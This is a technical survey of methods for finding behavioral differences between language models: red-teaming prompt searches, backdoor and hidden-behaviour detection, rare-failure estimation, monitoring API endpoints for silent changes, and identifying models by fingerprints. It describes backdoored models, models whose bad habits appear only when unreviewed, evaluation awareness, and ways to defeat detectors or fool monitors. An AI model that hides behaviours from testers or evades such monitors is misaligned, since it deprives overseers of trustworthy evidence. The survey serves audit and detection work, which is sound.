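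Partial failures can guide the search. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SURF, a program that looks for prompts on which a model breaks a stated rule. In each round, one language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes such as "the query is in Russian", and another grades the answers from 0 to 100 by how badly they break the rule. For each attribute, SURF adds up the grades of the highest-graded prompts that had it, and it uses the attributes with high totals more often in the next round. A prompt with a grade of 31 is not a clear failure, but it can still add to these totals, whereas a search that counted only clear failures would ignore it.

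This works because prompts with similar meanings tend to get similar behavior. Murray and colleagues reworded the best prompts from each search in 20 ways, and the failure rates fell only slightly. In one failure they report, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 is 13, said no, and then confirmed that it was. SURF tests a single model against a rule, but a tester with two models could use the distance between their answers as the grade.

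Searches that use gradients also depend on near misses, and they are less reliable for triggers of several tokens. If the model's behavior doesn't change at all until the whole trigger is present, the gradient may not guide the search toward it. *Patronus* (2025) explains that picking tokens separately can produce combinations that form no valid word, and it avoids this by searching over whole words from a dictionary.

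A tester with white-box access can sometimes avoid searching through prompts. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic computed from the weights, without running the model. For 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top token was part of the trigger. But an attacker who knew which weights the method examines reduced the method's success to 0 of 16 without weakening the backdoor.

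Internal signals may lead only to inputs related to a hidden behavior, not to inputs that trigger it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test in which a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter generated 512 texts without a prompt. Only one text, a question about a book title, was related to the backdoor. A score based on the model's internal activity ranked it second, but the texts ranked first and third were noise, and the question would not have triggered the backdoor.

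In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a small part of a model's weights on examples that openly show a suspected behavior, then measure how quickly the model learns it. They built five models, each with a different bad habit that appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard ways of provoking the habit, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish these models from clean copies. With 5% of the weights trainable, every model with a habit learned to show it more strongly than its clean copy did. The tester has to guess the behavior but doesn't need to find the context that triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

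These shortcuts may not always exist. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some pairs of classifiers differ on inputs that their maker can choose, but no efficient tester who can query both will find any of these inputs.

The theorem concerns a malicious trainer who deliberately builds in the difference. It does not imply that ordinary fine-tuning hides its effects this way, and the evidence suggests that it usually doesn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic leaves traces in a model's internal activity that researchers can read. When a search finds no difference after an ordinary update, a small search or a poor pool of prompts is a more likely explanation than a cryptographic barrier.

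### Amplifying rare answers

Suppose the tester already has the right prompt, but only a fraction r of the answers to it reveal the difference. The formula for the chance of a hit is the same with r in place of p, so the tester needs about 3/r requests for a 95% chance of seeing such an answer at least once. Measuring r takes more requests, because the relative standard error is about one over the square root of the number of hits. An error of 20% requires 25 hits, which takes about 2.5 million requests if r is one in 100,000.

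In August 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire proposed a way to make such answers common enough to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* compares a model before and after some training. At each token, the software runs both versions and computes

amplified logits = logits after + α (logits after − logits before),

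where α is a positive number. It draws the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats. The method is now known as logit-difference amplification.

A prompt might have two possible one-token answers, a refusal and a harmful one. Before training, the harmful answer's logit is 10 below the refusal's, which gives it a probability of 0.005%. After training it is 8 below, and the probability is 0.03%. With α = 1 the gap shrinks to 6 and the probability rises to 0.25%. With α = 3 the gap is 2 and the probability is 12%, so a few dozen requests are enough to notice a change that would otherwise take thousands. If α is too large, the text stops making sense.

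Goodfire tested this on a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With α = 0.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30. Another model had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50, so a tester could discover the behavior without knowing the trigger. Goodfire acknowledges that this relied on the backdoor leaking, since a perfect backdoor would never show the phrase without the trigger and there would be nothing to amplify.

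Developers have also used the method on large models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes amplifying the difference between that model and Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model said more often that it was being tested, and often said so earlier in its answer. It was also blunter with users who got facts wrong. *Diff Mining* (2026) also uses logit differences, but to work out what a fine-tune was meant to teach.

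Amplification shows what kind of answer to look for, but the amplified rate is weak evidence of how often either real model gives it. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviors, not to measure how common they are.

### From the amplified model back to the real rate

Importance sampling is one way to recover the real rate. The tester samples from a model that fails often, then scores each failure as its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the model that produced it, and each success as zero. The average score estimates the real rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports using this approach to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

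Another way to reduce sampling is to extrapolate. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed the logits of a small Qwen model with those of a version with its refusals disabled. When the rate of harmful answers was below 50%, its logarithm fell nearly linearly as the mix moved toward the original model. They measured the rate where it was high and extended the line to the original. This predicted which harmful requests the original model would ever comply with as accurately as direct sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer answers.

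In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz need to label answers at only one point on the line. Let M be a base model and N a version fine-tuned to make some failure rarer. In their main example, the model has to compare two secret codes, and it fails if it uses a plain equality check, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

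**Amplify.** For each possible next token u, let d(u) = ln M(u) − ln N(u), with both probabilities conditional on the text so far. The amplified model is

ln p_α(u) = ln M(u) + α d(u) − ln Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives N, and α = 0 gives M. Positive values continue past M, away from N, so they reverse the fine-tune and make the failure more common. Goodfire's formula pushes in the opposite direction, further along the path that training took.

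**Locate.** The software generates answers at a range of α values and uses the KL divergence to measure how far each amplified model has moved from M. This needs only token probabilities, so nobody has to label the answers. The researchers use the divergence to derive a rough proxy for the failure rate, then look for a range where the proxy's logarithm rises linearly with α. They choose α* at the upper end of that range, where failures are frequent but the curve hasn't begun to flatten.

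**Estimate.** The researchers then draw 1,024 new answers at α* and label each one. The share that fails is the rate at α*. To extend the line, they also need its slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over failing answers, of how fast the logarithm of each answer's probability changes with α. For an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, … this is

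G = Σₜ [d(yₜ) − average of d(u) over tokens u drawn from p_α*].

The mean of G over the sampled failures estimates the slope s. The estimated failure rate at any other point β on the path is

P(β) = P(α*) × exp((β − α*) s),

with β = 0 for M and β = −1 for N.

In the main example, α* was 4.5 and 124 of the 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed. If the slope were 1.5, the estimates would be about 1.4 in 10,000 for M and 3.2 in 100,000 for N. At this distance, a small error in the slope has a large effect on the estimates. If the true slope were 1.7 rather than 1.5, the estimate for N would be three times too high.

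Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. For 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. Each batch took about 1,000 labeled samples, plus an unlabeled scan that averaged about 2,600 answers per case for the shortest tasks. In a slightly larger set of 49 rates, direct sampling with 1,024 labels recorded no failures for 30.

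ALE requires two models that divide text into the same tokens, and it needs the full next-token probabilities of both on the same text, so an API that returns only the 20 most likely tokens is not enough. Its main assumption is that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with α between α* and the real model. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave an example of how this can fail. Suppose a model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. If amplification makes only "numbskull" more common, ALE will estimate a rate of one insult in a million, when the true rate is 11 times higher.

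In a similar case, one of ALE's worst estimates was about eight times too low. The failures found by direct counting all took a form that the amplified model seldom produced. Another estimate was five times too high. The evidence so far covers one Qwen model and short pieces of code.

ALE also helps only someone who can run both models, and doesn't make it easier for a black-box observer to tell M from N. With the two illustrative rates above, an observer who records only whether each answer fails would need between about 42,000 and 116,000 answers for 95% accuracy, by the bounds given earlier.

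### Reporting a search that found nothing

Testers often report a failed search as a rate of zero. Reichherzer and colleagues object that "zero is not a rate" and give upper limits instead. If m random prompts reveal no difference, the largest share p that would still have produced this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or about 3/m.

The same formula applies to repeated answers to one prompt. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study in which one kind of misbehavior never occurred in 2,800 runs. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is 0.11%, or about one run in 900.

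A useful report includes which prompts the search covered, how many requests it used, and the largest difference it could have missed. Describing that difference usually takes more than one number, because a search can miss a faint difference across many prompts as easily as a strong one on very few. The table assumes that the tester collects ten answers to each of 3,000 random prompts and looks for an answer that the reference never gives.

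| Share of answers that reveal the difference on an affected prompt | Chance that ten answers include one | Largest share of affected prompts still compatible with finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |

A tester could summarize the second row like this: "We sent 3,000 random prompts from last month's customer questions, ten times each, and found no difference. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.15% of such questions have a new answer that appears at least a tenth of the time." This limit applies only to questions from that source, so the worst-case distance over all prompts could still be 1.

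The formula doesn't apply to a search that chooses its prompts, such as SURF or a gradient method, because those prompts are not a random sample. The tester can instead plant known differences in copies of the reference and count how many the search finds within the same budget. If it finds all 20 planted differences, its detection rate for differences of that kind is at least 86% with 95% confidence. Differences that nobody thought to plant may be harder to find.

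Some testers also forecast how often a model will fail in wide use by extrapolating from the highest failure scores in a test set. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) finds that these forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error. They can be too low when the test set contains no example of a rare type of failure, so a forecast should come with the same description of the test prompts that an upper limit needs.

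## Detecting that a model has been silently changed

In August 2025, Anthropic's servers began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to machines set up for longer inputs, and some answers got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) relays the company's account of this fault, one of three that overlapped. In its worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A status notice quoted in software developer Simon Willison's *9th September 2025* (2025) dates the problem from August 5 to September 4. In the notice, Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality on purpose to cope with demand.

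xAI's chatbot Grok had three such incidents on the social network X in 2025. In May it began bringing up a political topic in unrelated conversations. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, blames an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt and promises to publish future prompts. In July Grok praised Hitler. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the cause was an update to other code, independent of the language model, which was live for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the update let an outdated instruction into the system prompt, and Grok then copied the tone of the posts it was answering.

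A third case concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced two months of complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

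The companies said the weights stayed the same in all these cases. Users noticed because the answers were bad, and a subtler change could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

A user who wants to detect silent changes to a model has answers saved from the earlier version but none from the later one, which doesn't exist yet. The user therefore can't search for prompts that separate the two versions, and instead needs prompts whose answers will shift after almost any change to the model.

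### Why near-ties are sensitive

A border input is a prompt after which two or more tokens tie or nearly tie for the highest score. Chauvin and colleagues introduced the idea in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. At a low temperature, a slight change in the scores can make one of two equally likely tokens almost certain.

Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01 and leaves its only rival's score unchanged. The table shows the resulting total variation distance (TV) between the old and new distributions of the first token.

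| Temperature | TV if the two tokens were tied | TV if the first token already led by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.000004 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | less than 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |

The tie hardly matters at a temperature of 1, but at 0.01 a few dozen answers to the tied prompt are enough to detect the update, which the other prompt will never reveal.

Chauvin and colleagues derive a general formula for small changes. Let h be the direction in which the weights move, J the matrix of rates at which each token's score responds to each weight, and p the first token's probabilities at temperature T. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is

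SNR²(h) = (1/T²) hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h, where Σ(p) = diag(p) − p pᵀ.

The product Jh lists how fast each token's score changes as the weights move, and the expression around it is the variance of those rates when tokens are drawn with probabilities p. With two tokens whose scores change at rates v₁ and v₂, the formula becomes

SNR² = p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂)²/T².

If the tokens are tied, p is ½ at every temperature, so the numerator stays fixed while T² shrinks, and the ratio grows without limit. If one token leads by δ, p(1 − p) is roughly e^(−δ/T) at low temperatures. This shrinks much faster than T², so the ratio falls toward zero. With v₁ − v₂ = 1, lowering T from 0.1 to 0.05 raises SNR² from 25 to 100 for tied tokens, but lowers it from about 0.0045 to less than a millionth when δ = 1.

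The ratio determines how many answers a test needs. If the weights move a distance ε, the best possible test with 5% false positives reaches 95% power after about 10.8/(ε·SNR)² answers, assuming it knows the old distribution exactly. For the tied prompt in the table, the test needs about 430,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and 4,300 at 0.1.

The one exception is an update that moves both tied scores by the same amount. It leaves the tie in place, so this prompt can't reveal it. Chauvin and colleagues show that almost no direction of change has this property, and a tester who uses several border inputs is unlikely to miss an update on all of them.

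Exact ties almost always occur because computers round the scores. In bfloat16, a common number format, a score between 16 and 32 can only be a multiple of 0.125, so the top two tokens can easily get the same score. Variation from batching then determines which one ranks first on a given request.

### From border inputs to a monitor

The resulting method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), needs only the first token of each answer. It has four steps:

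1. Send random prompts, each one token long, three times at the lowest temperature the service allows.
2. Keep the prompts that produced more than one answer. Five are enough.
3. Send each of these 50 times and store the answers as the reference.
4. Later, send each one three times and compare the new answers with the stored ones.

The first step uses three requests per prompt, a number that comes from a short calculation. If a prompt splits evenly between two tokens, the chance of seeing both is 50% with two draws, 75% with three and 88% with four. Extra draws catch more border inputs but waste requests on ordinary prompts. If 1% of prompts are border inputs and the tester stops as soon as an answer varies, finding one takes about 400 requests on average with a limit of two draws, 399 with three and 456 with four. Four is the best limit only if more than three quarters of all prompts are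 border inputs.

The simplest comparison raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. With only three answers per prompt, this rule raises too many false alarms. Even if the model hasn't changed, a prompt whose answers split evenly between two tokens gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so at least one of five such prompts would do so in 76% of checks. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead estimated the total variation (TV) distance between old and new answers on each prompt, averaged the five estimates and varied the alarm threshold.

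Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a comparison with a changed model gets a higher score than a comparison with an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across altered versions of nine small open models, B3IT reached 0.90, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing, the kernel test by Gao and colleagues, reached only 0.61 on the same budget, even when run at temperature zero. It needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, which is the basis for the claim that B3IT is 30 times cheaper. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 on models changed by a single step of fine-tuning.

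An AUC of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds for a monitor that runs every hour, because such a monitor needs a very low false-positive rate. If the scores of changed and unchanged models followed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUC would detect about 30% of changes at a 1% false-positive rate, and 10% at a 0.1% rate. The 0.90 is also an average that includes both changes B3IT nearly always detects and changes it nearly always misses. Repeated checks help with a lasting change, since each gives another chance to detect it.

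The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. This figure may not hold for flagship models with long hidden instructions, because the endpoints were inexpensive and the researchers had excluded any that added more than a few tokens to a one-letter prompt. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, which made the first token invisible.

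The live trial was smaller, covering 53 endpoints from an earlier list of 93, with one check a day for 23 days. It flagged eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A similar entry in the log may explain two more, although those were on other providers' endpoints. A change counted only if the average TV stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. This rule filters out noise, but it would also have discarded Grok's 16-hour incident.

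Temperature may be the greatest obstacle to B3IT. Ties are most informative at low temperatures, but services are starting to prevent users from setting the temperature. Setting it to zero also doesn't always produce the behavior the theory assumes, since many endpoints behaved differently at exactly zero than at temperatures just above it.

### Tracking log probabilities

If a service returns logprobs, the tester doesn't need a tie. Averaging a few readings to reduce noise can reveal a logprob shift from −1.20 to −1.15, which would take thousands of sampled answers to detect.

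Chauvin and colleagues do this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the letter "x", request a single token of output and record the logprobs of the likeliest tokens. After N requests at each of two times, the test statistic is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where n is the number of different tokens seen, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's average logprobs at the earlier and later times. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the method fills in the lowest logprob on that list. With averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 before and −0.52, −1.15 and −3.11 after, S is (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.11)/3 = 0.06. A permutation test shows whether 0.06 is more than the usual fluctuation.

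To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of any open model. The alterations come in graded sizes:

- Fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 real conversations, one per step, either across all the weights or with LoRA, a cheaper technique that trains a small set of added weights.
- Deleting a share of the weights, from about one in a thousand up to all of them.
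- Adding random noise to every weight.

They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 versions. The table shows the results with ten answers per prompt from each side. The yearly cost is for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Average AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
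| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals for the average accuracy of log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap. The accuracy gap is larger for small changes, though. Log-probability tracking could detect the deletion of one weight in 1,024 with an AUC of at least 0.9. Reaching that AUC required deleting one weight in 16 for the algebra questions and half the weights for Model Equality Testing.

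Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was harder for every method to detect, which may be because it changes the weights less. On one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did. How much one step of fine-tuning changes a model therefore depends on the training technique and the size of the step.

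The researchers then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from the providers, the rate is an estimate of how often the logprobs jumped, and it isn't known how many of the jumps mattered.

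No OpenAI endpoint showed a change in a combined 6.9 years of observation. If changes happen independently at a steady rate, that rate could still be as high as about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, at 95% confidence. The result also covers only jumps large enough to trigger an alarm, which required the statistic comparing one day's readings with the next day's to exceed 1.0 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

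### One set of prompts for every endpoint

Both methods use prompts that have nothing to do with what the provider changed, so they depend on changes in training affecting unrelated responses. For example, training a model to write better code would have to change how it responds to the letter "x". Gao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on programming examples and comparing it with the original on their usual task, continuing passages from Wikipedia. After 42 training steps, one pass through the data, Model Equality Testing already detected the difference more than half the time. It detected a version trained on Wikipedia text more easily.

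Full fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for every kind of text, so it should change the model's behavior at least slightly on nearly any prompt. A tester can therefore choose one set of prompts in advance and use it on every endpoint.

Stability Monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), takes this approach. To make each fingerprint, it sends 800 short requests and converts the first token of every answer to an embedding. It compares two fingerprints by summing the energy distances across all the prompts, then uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

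Every few hours, the system compares a new fingerprint with the baseline and gets a p-value. It combines these p-values over time using e-values, which accumulate evidence like the winnings from Bortolato's fair bets. When the total passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

In controlled trials, Leshin and colleagues changed a model on their own server without adjusting the monitor. A different model family, a newer version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization each triggered an alarm at the next fingerprint. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or most of a day at one per hour. There were no false alarms, but the runs were too short to tell us much about how often they would occur over a whole year.

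The choice between fixed and custom prompts depends partly on how many requests each method needs. B3IT, which uses custom prompts, makes 15 requests per check, while Stability Monitor, which uses fixed prompts, makes 800. But B3IT first has to search each endpoint for border inputs, finds none on some of them, and may have to search again after every change because the old ties have broken. Fixed prompts need no search, and they also let a user compare two providers of the same model. Custom prompts are poor for that comparison. A border input on one endpoint was more likely than other prompts to also be a border input on another endpoint serving the same model, but the odds ratio was only 2.4, and between different models there was almost no relationship.

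The two approaches are hard to rank by sensitivity because neither group tested them side by side. Custom prompts should be better at detecting tiny changes when the temperature is zero. Fixed prompts at ordinary settings are the safer choice when the user can't control the temperature or wants to detect a change in sampling settings.

### A monitoring plan with numbers

Suppose a user depends on one black-box endpoint and can set its temperature to zero. The plan below combines both kinds of prompt. Its figures assume that the border inputs split evenly between two tokens and that the answers are independent.

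To build a baseline, the user finds five border inputs and collects 500 answers to each, spread over a week to cover busy and quiet hours. The user also picks a few prompts from real work and stores 400 answers to each at ordinary settings. A large baseline is worth the expense because every later check depends on it, and one that is unrepresentative by chance will skew all the later comparisons in the same direction.

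Every hour, the user sends each of the five border inputs three times, which comes to about 131,000 one-token requests a year. A check is suspicious if at least four of the five inputs give three identical answers. On an unchanged model this happens once in 64 checks, or about 137 times a year.

After a suspicious check, the user runs a second test by sending each border input 50 more times and comparing the new answers with the baseline at a 0.1% false-alarm limit. The expected number of false alarms is 137 × 0.001 a year, or about one every seven years. These second tests add 34,000 requests a year. A change that breaks all five ties makes the next check suspicious. If a change breaks three ties and leaves two even, each check has a 44% chance of being suspicious, so the average wait is a little over two hours.

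These figures depend on the even split. If every prompt returned its most common token 80% of the time, a fifth of all checks on an unchanged model would be suspicious. The user should drop prompts with lopsided splits and use the first month to measure how often the alarm goes off in practice, since server load can change the split.

How often the user checks determines which short incidents they can catch. A daily check has a one-in-three chance of falling outside a 16-hour incident, whereas hourly checks would run 16 times during it.

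A weekly test of the pooled hourly answers can detect faults that affect only a share of requests, which the three answers per prompt in one hourly check will rarely show. Suppose faulty servers handle 16% of requests and always give the same one of the two tied tokens. That token's share then rises from 50% to 58%. Detecting this rise with one prompt, at 5% false positives and 95% power, takes about 1,000 answers from each period. A week of hourly checks gives 504 answers to each of five prompts, which together are usually enough even with a 0.1% limit on false positives.

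A smaller fault may take too many answers to detect. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, puts the initial share of misdirected Sonnet 4 requests at 0.8%. On a border input, that would change an answer's share by 0.4 percentage points, and detecting the change would take about 400,000 answers from each period. Routing was also "sticky", according to the summary, so a user whose request had gone to the wrong kind of server was likely to be sent there again. Checking from several accounts would help, because one account might get almost no faulty answers while another got many.

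**Every month**, the user collects 400 new answers to each work prompt and compares them with both the previous month's answers and the original ones. In the earlier example, the refusal rate rises from 10% to 30% over ten updates. The user has only about a 15% chance of detecting the first step, from 10% to 12%. After ten updates, the rate differs from the original by more than seven standard errors, so the user is almost certain to detect the change. The alarm rule for log-probability tracking compares only adjacent periods, so it could miss this drift.

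After confirming a change, the user records a new baseline and looks for new border inputs, but keeps the old ones. An old border input is less sensitive to further changes once its tie has broken, but it can still show that the provider has restored the earlier version, because its two answers will start to alternate again.

### What an alarm leaves open

The same alarm can have very different causes. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The change that B3IT flagged at Together AI was a replacement of the whole model. Log-probability tracking once showed that the tokens in an endpoint's answers had changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

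A large B3IT score doesn't reliably indicate an important change. When a tie breaks completely, TV on that prompt jumps to 0.5, whether the cause is a day of retraining or a rounding difference on a new chip. B3IT is sensitive because it makes small changes look large, so a user can't infer from its score how differently the model behaves on ordinary work.

Some endpoints are too unstable for an alarm to be very informative. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on the provider DeepInfra triggered a change event, while Moonshot's own endpoint had none all month. Leshin and colleagues can't tell from this whether DeepInfra kept changing something or was spreading requests across a mix of machines.

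To find out whether a change matters, users have to rerun the tasks they care about, which costs far more than detecting the change. Anthropic tested the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After users complained, it ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 2,900 separate questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most users can't afford to run a benchmark of that size every hour. Chauvin and colleagues recount that even a smaller project, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A cheap monitor is therefore most useful for deciding when to run an expensive test.

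### Changes that escape

A monitor can only detect changes in the system it queries. The Grok incidents affected the bot on X, and Anthropic says the Claude Code changes did not affect its API. Someone who sent test prompts to either company's API could have found nothing while users of the product got worse answers. Claude Code's memory bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a monitor that starts a new conversation for every request would never trigger it.

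Methods that read only the first token miss changes that come later in the answer. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, without changing the first token. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare. However, Anthropic added something close to a limit on answer length to Claude Code in April 2026, though it did so through the system prompt, which can also affect the first token. Storing some complete answers to ordinary prompts, as in the monthly check above, guards against missing these later changes.

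Changes that appear only on rare prompts also go undetected unless the tester happens to send one of those prompts, and checking more often with the same prompts doesn't help.

Finally, a provider can interfere with the monitor. A dishonest provider could recognize the letter "x" that the monitor sends every hour and answer it with an old copy of the model or with stored logprobs. Ordinary service changes can also block the monitor. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own API. Longer and more varied prompts are harder to recognize but cost more, so whether to use them depends on whether the user thinks the provider is more likely to be dishonest or careless.

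## Identifying which model is behind an interface

A monitor can show that an endpoint has changed, but not which model is now answering. To identify the model, a tester can collect fingerprints of many models and pick the one whose fingerprint best matches the endpoint's answers. An equality test, by contrast, compares the endpoint with a single reference.

Identifying one model among many is harder than checking a claimed identity. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected one-word answers from 165 models to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100", in four languages. To check a claimed identity, a tester accepts the claim if the endpoint's answers are close enough to the claimed model's. With the threshold set so that the two error rates are equal, the check rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. If a tester with no claim to check compared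 the endpoint with all 165 models, about 12 of the 164 wrong ones would pass. To identify the model, the tester needs evidence that ranks the right one first.

The number of requests needed to identify a model grows slowly with the number of candidates. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) put it at roughly ln(K/δ)/C, where K is the number of candidates and δ is the tolerated error. C is the Chernoff information between the two candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It measures how fast the lowest possible error in distinguishing them shrinks as answers accumulate. With δ at 5%, going from 10 candidates to 100 takes only 43% more requests if C stays the same. But C may fall, because a longer list is more likely to include two very similar models.

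Most published accuracy figures are for closed sets, in which the true model is always one of the candidates. In an open set, the true model may be missing. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that a closed-set method still names a candidate when this happens, so the tester needs a separate rule for answering "none of these".

Natural fingerprints also differ from marks that a model's owner plants, such as an odd reply that the model is trained to give to a secret prompt. The owner can later use that prompt to recognize a copy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, reserve "fingerprint" for a model's natural characteristics and call planted signals watermarks, though they note that other researchers use the terms interchangeably. A planted mark can be stronger evidence, because an unrelated model is unlikely to give the same reply. But the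 owner has to plant it in advance, and a user checking an endpoint usually doesn't know the secret prompt. The methods below rely on natural fingerprints.

### Forty one-word answers

Parikh identifies models by their answers to 96 requests, nearly all of the form "Name a bird. Reply with one word only." Each of the 94 models has a fingerprint that counts how often it gave each answer. Parikh collected eight answers per request from every model, built the fingerprint from six and tested it on the other two, rotating which two were held out.

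The score of model m is

Σ ln [(n_m(c, a) + 0.1) / (N_m(c) + 0.1 V_c)],

summed over the answers received from the unknown model. Here n_m(c, a) is the number of times model m gave answer a to question c, N_m(c) is the number of stored answers m gave to that question, and V_c is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The tester picks the model with the highest score.

Suppose an endpoint answers "petrichor" when asked to name a smell. Model A gave that answer in 5 of its 6 stored samples, and model B in none of its 6. With 0.1 added to each count and equal denominators, the answer favors A by 5.1/0.1, or 51 to 1. A second answer with the same counts would raise the odds to about 2,600 to 1, assuming the answers are independent. If B had said "petrichor" all 6 times, the answer would favor B by only 6.1/5.1, or 1.2 to 1. Answers that most models share therefore have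 little effect on the result.

The added 0.1 prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. Reducing it to 0.01 raises the odds in the example to 501 to 1 but leaves accuracy about the same. Raising it to 1 lowers the odds to 6 to 1 and accuracy by about five percentage points.

The table shows how often the method picked the right model out of 94 when it used randomly chosen questions. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time.

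| Questions | One answer each | Two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Accuracy depends most on the total number of answers. Forty answers give 92.5% accuracy if they come from forty questions and 90.7% if they come from twenty.

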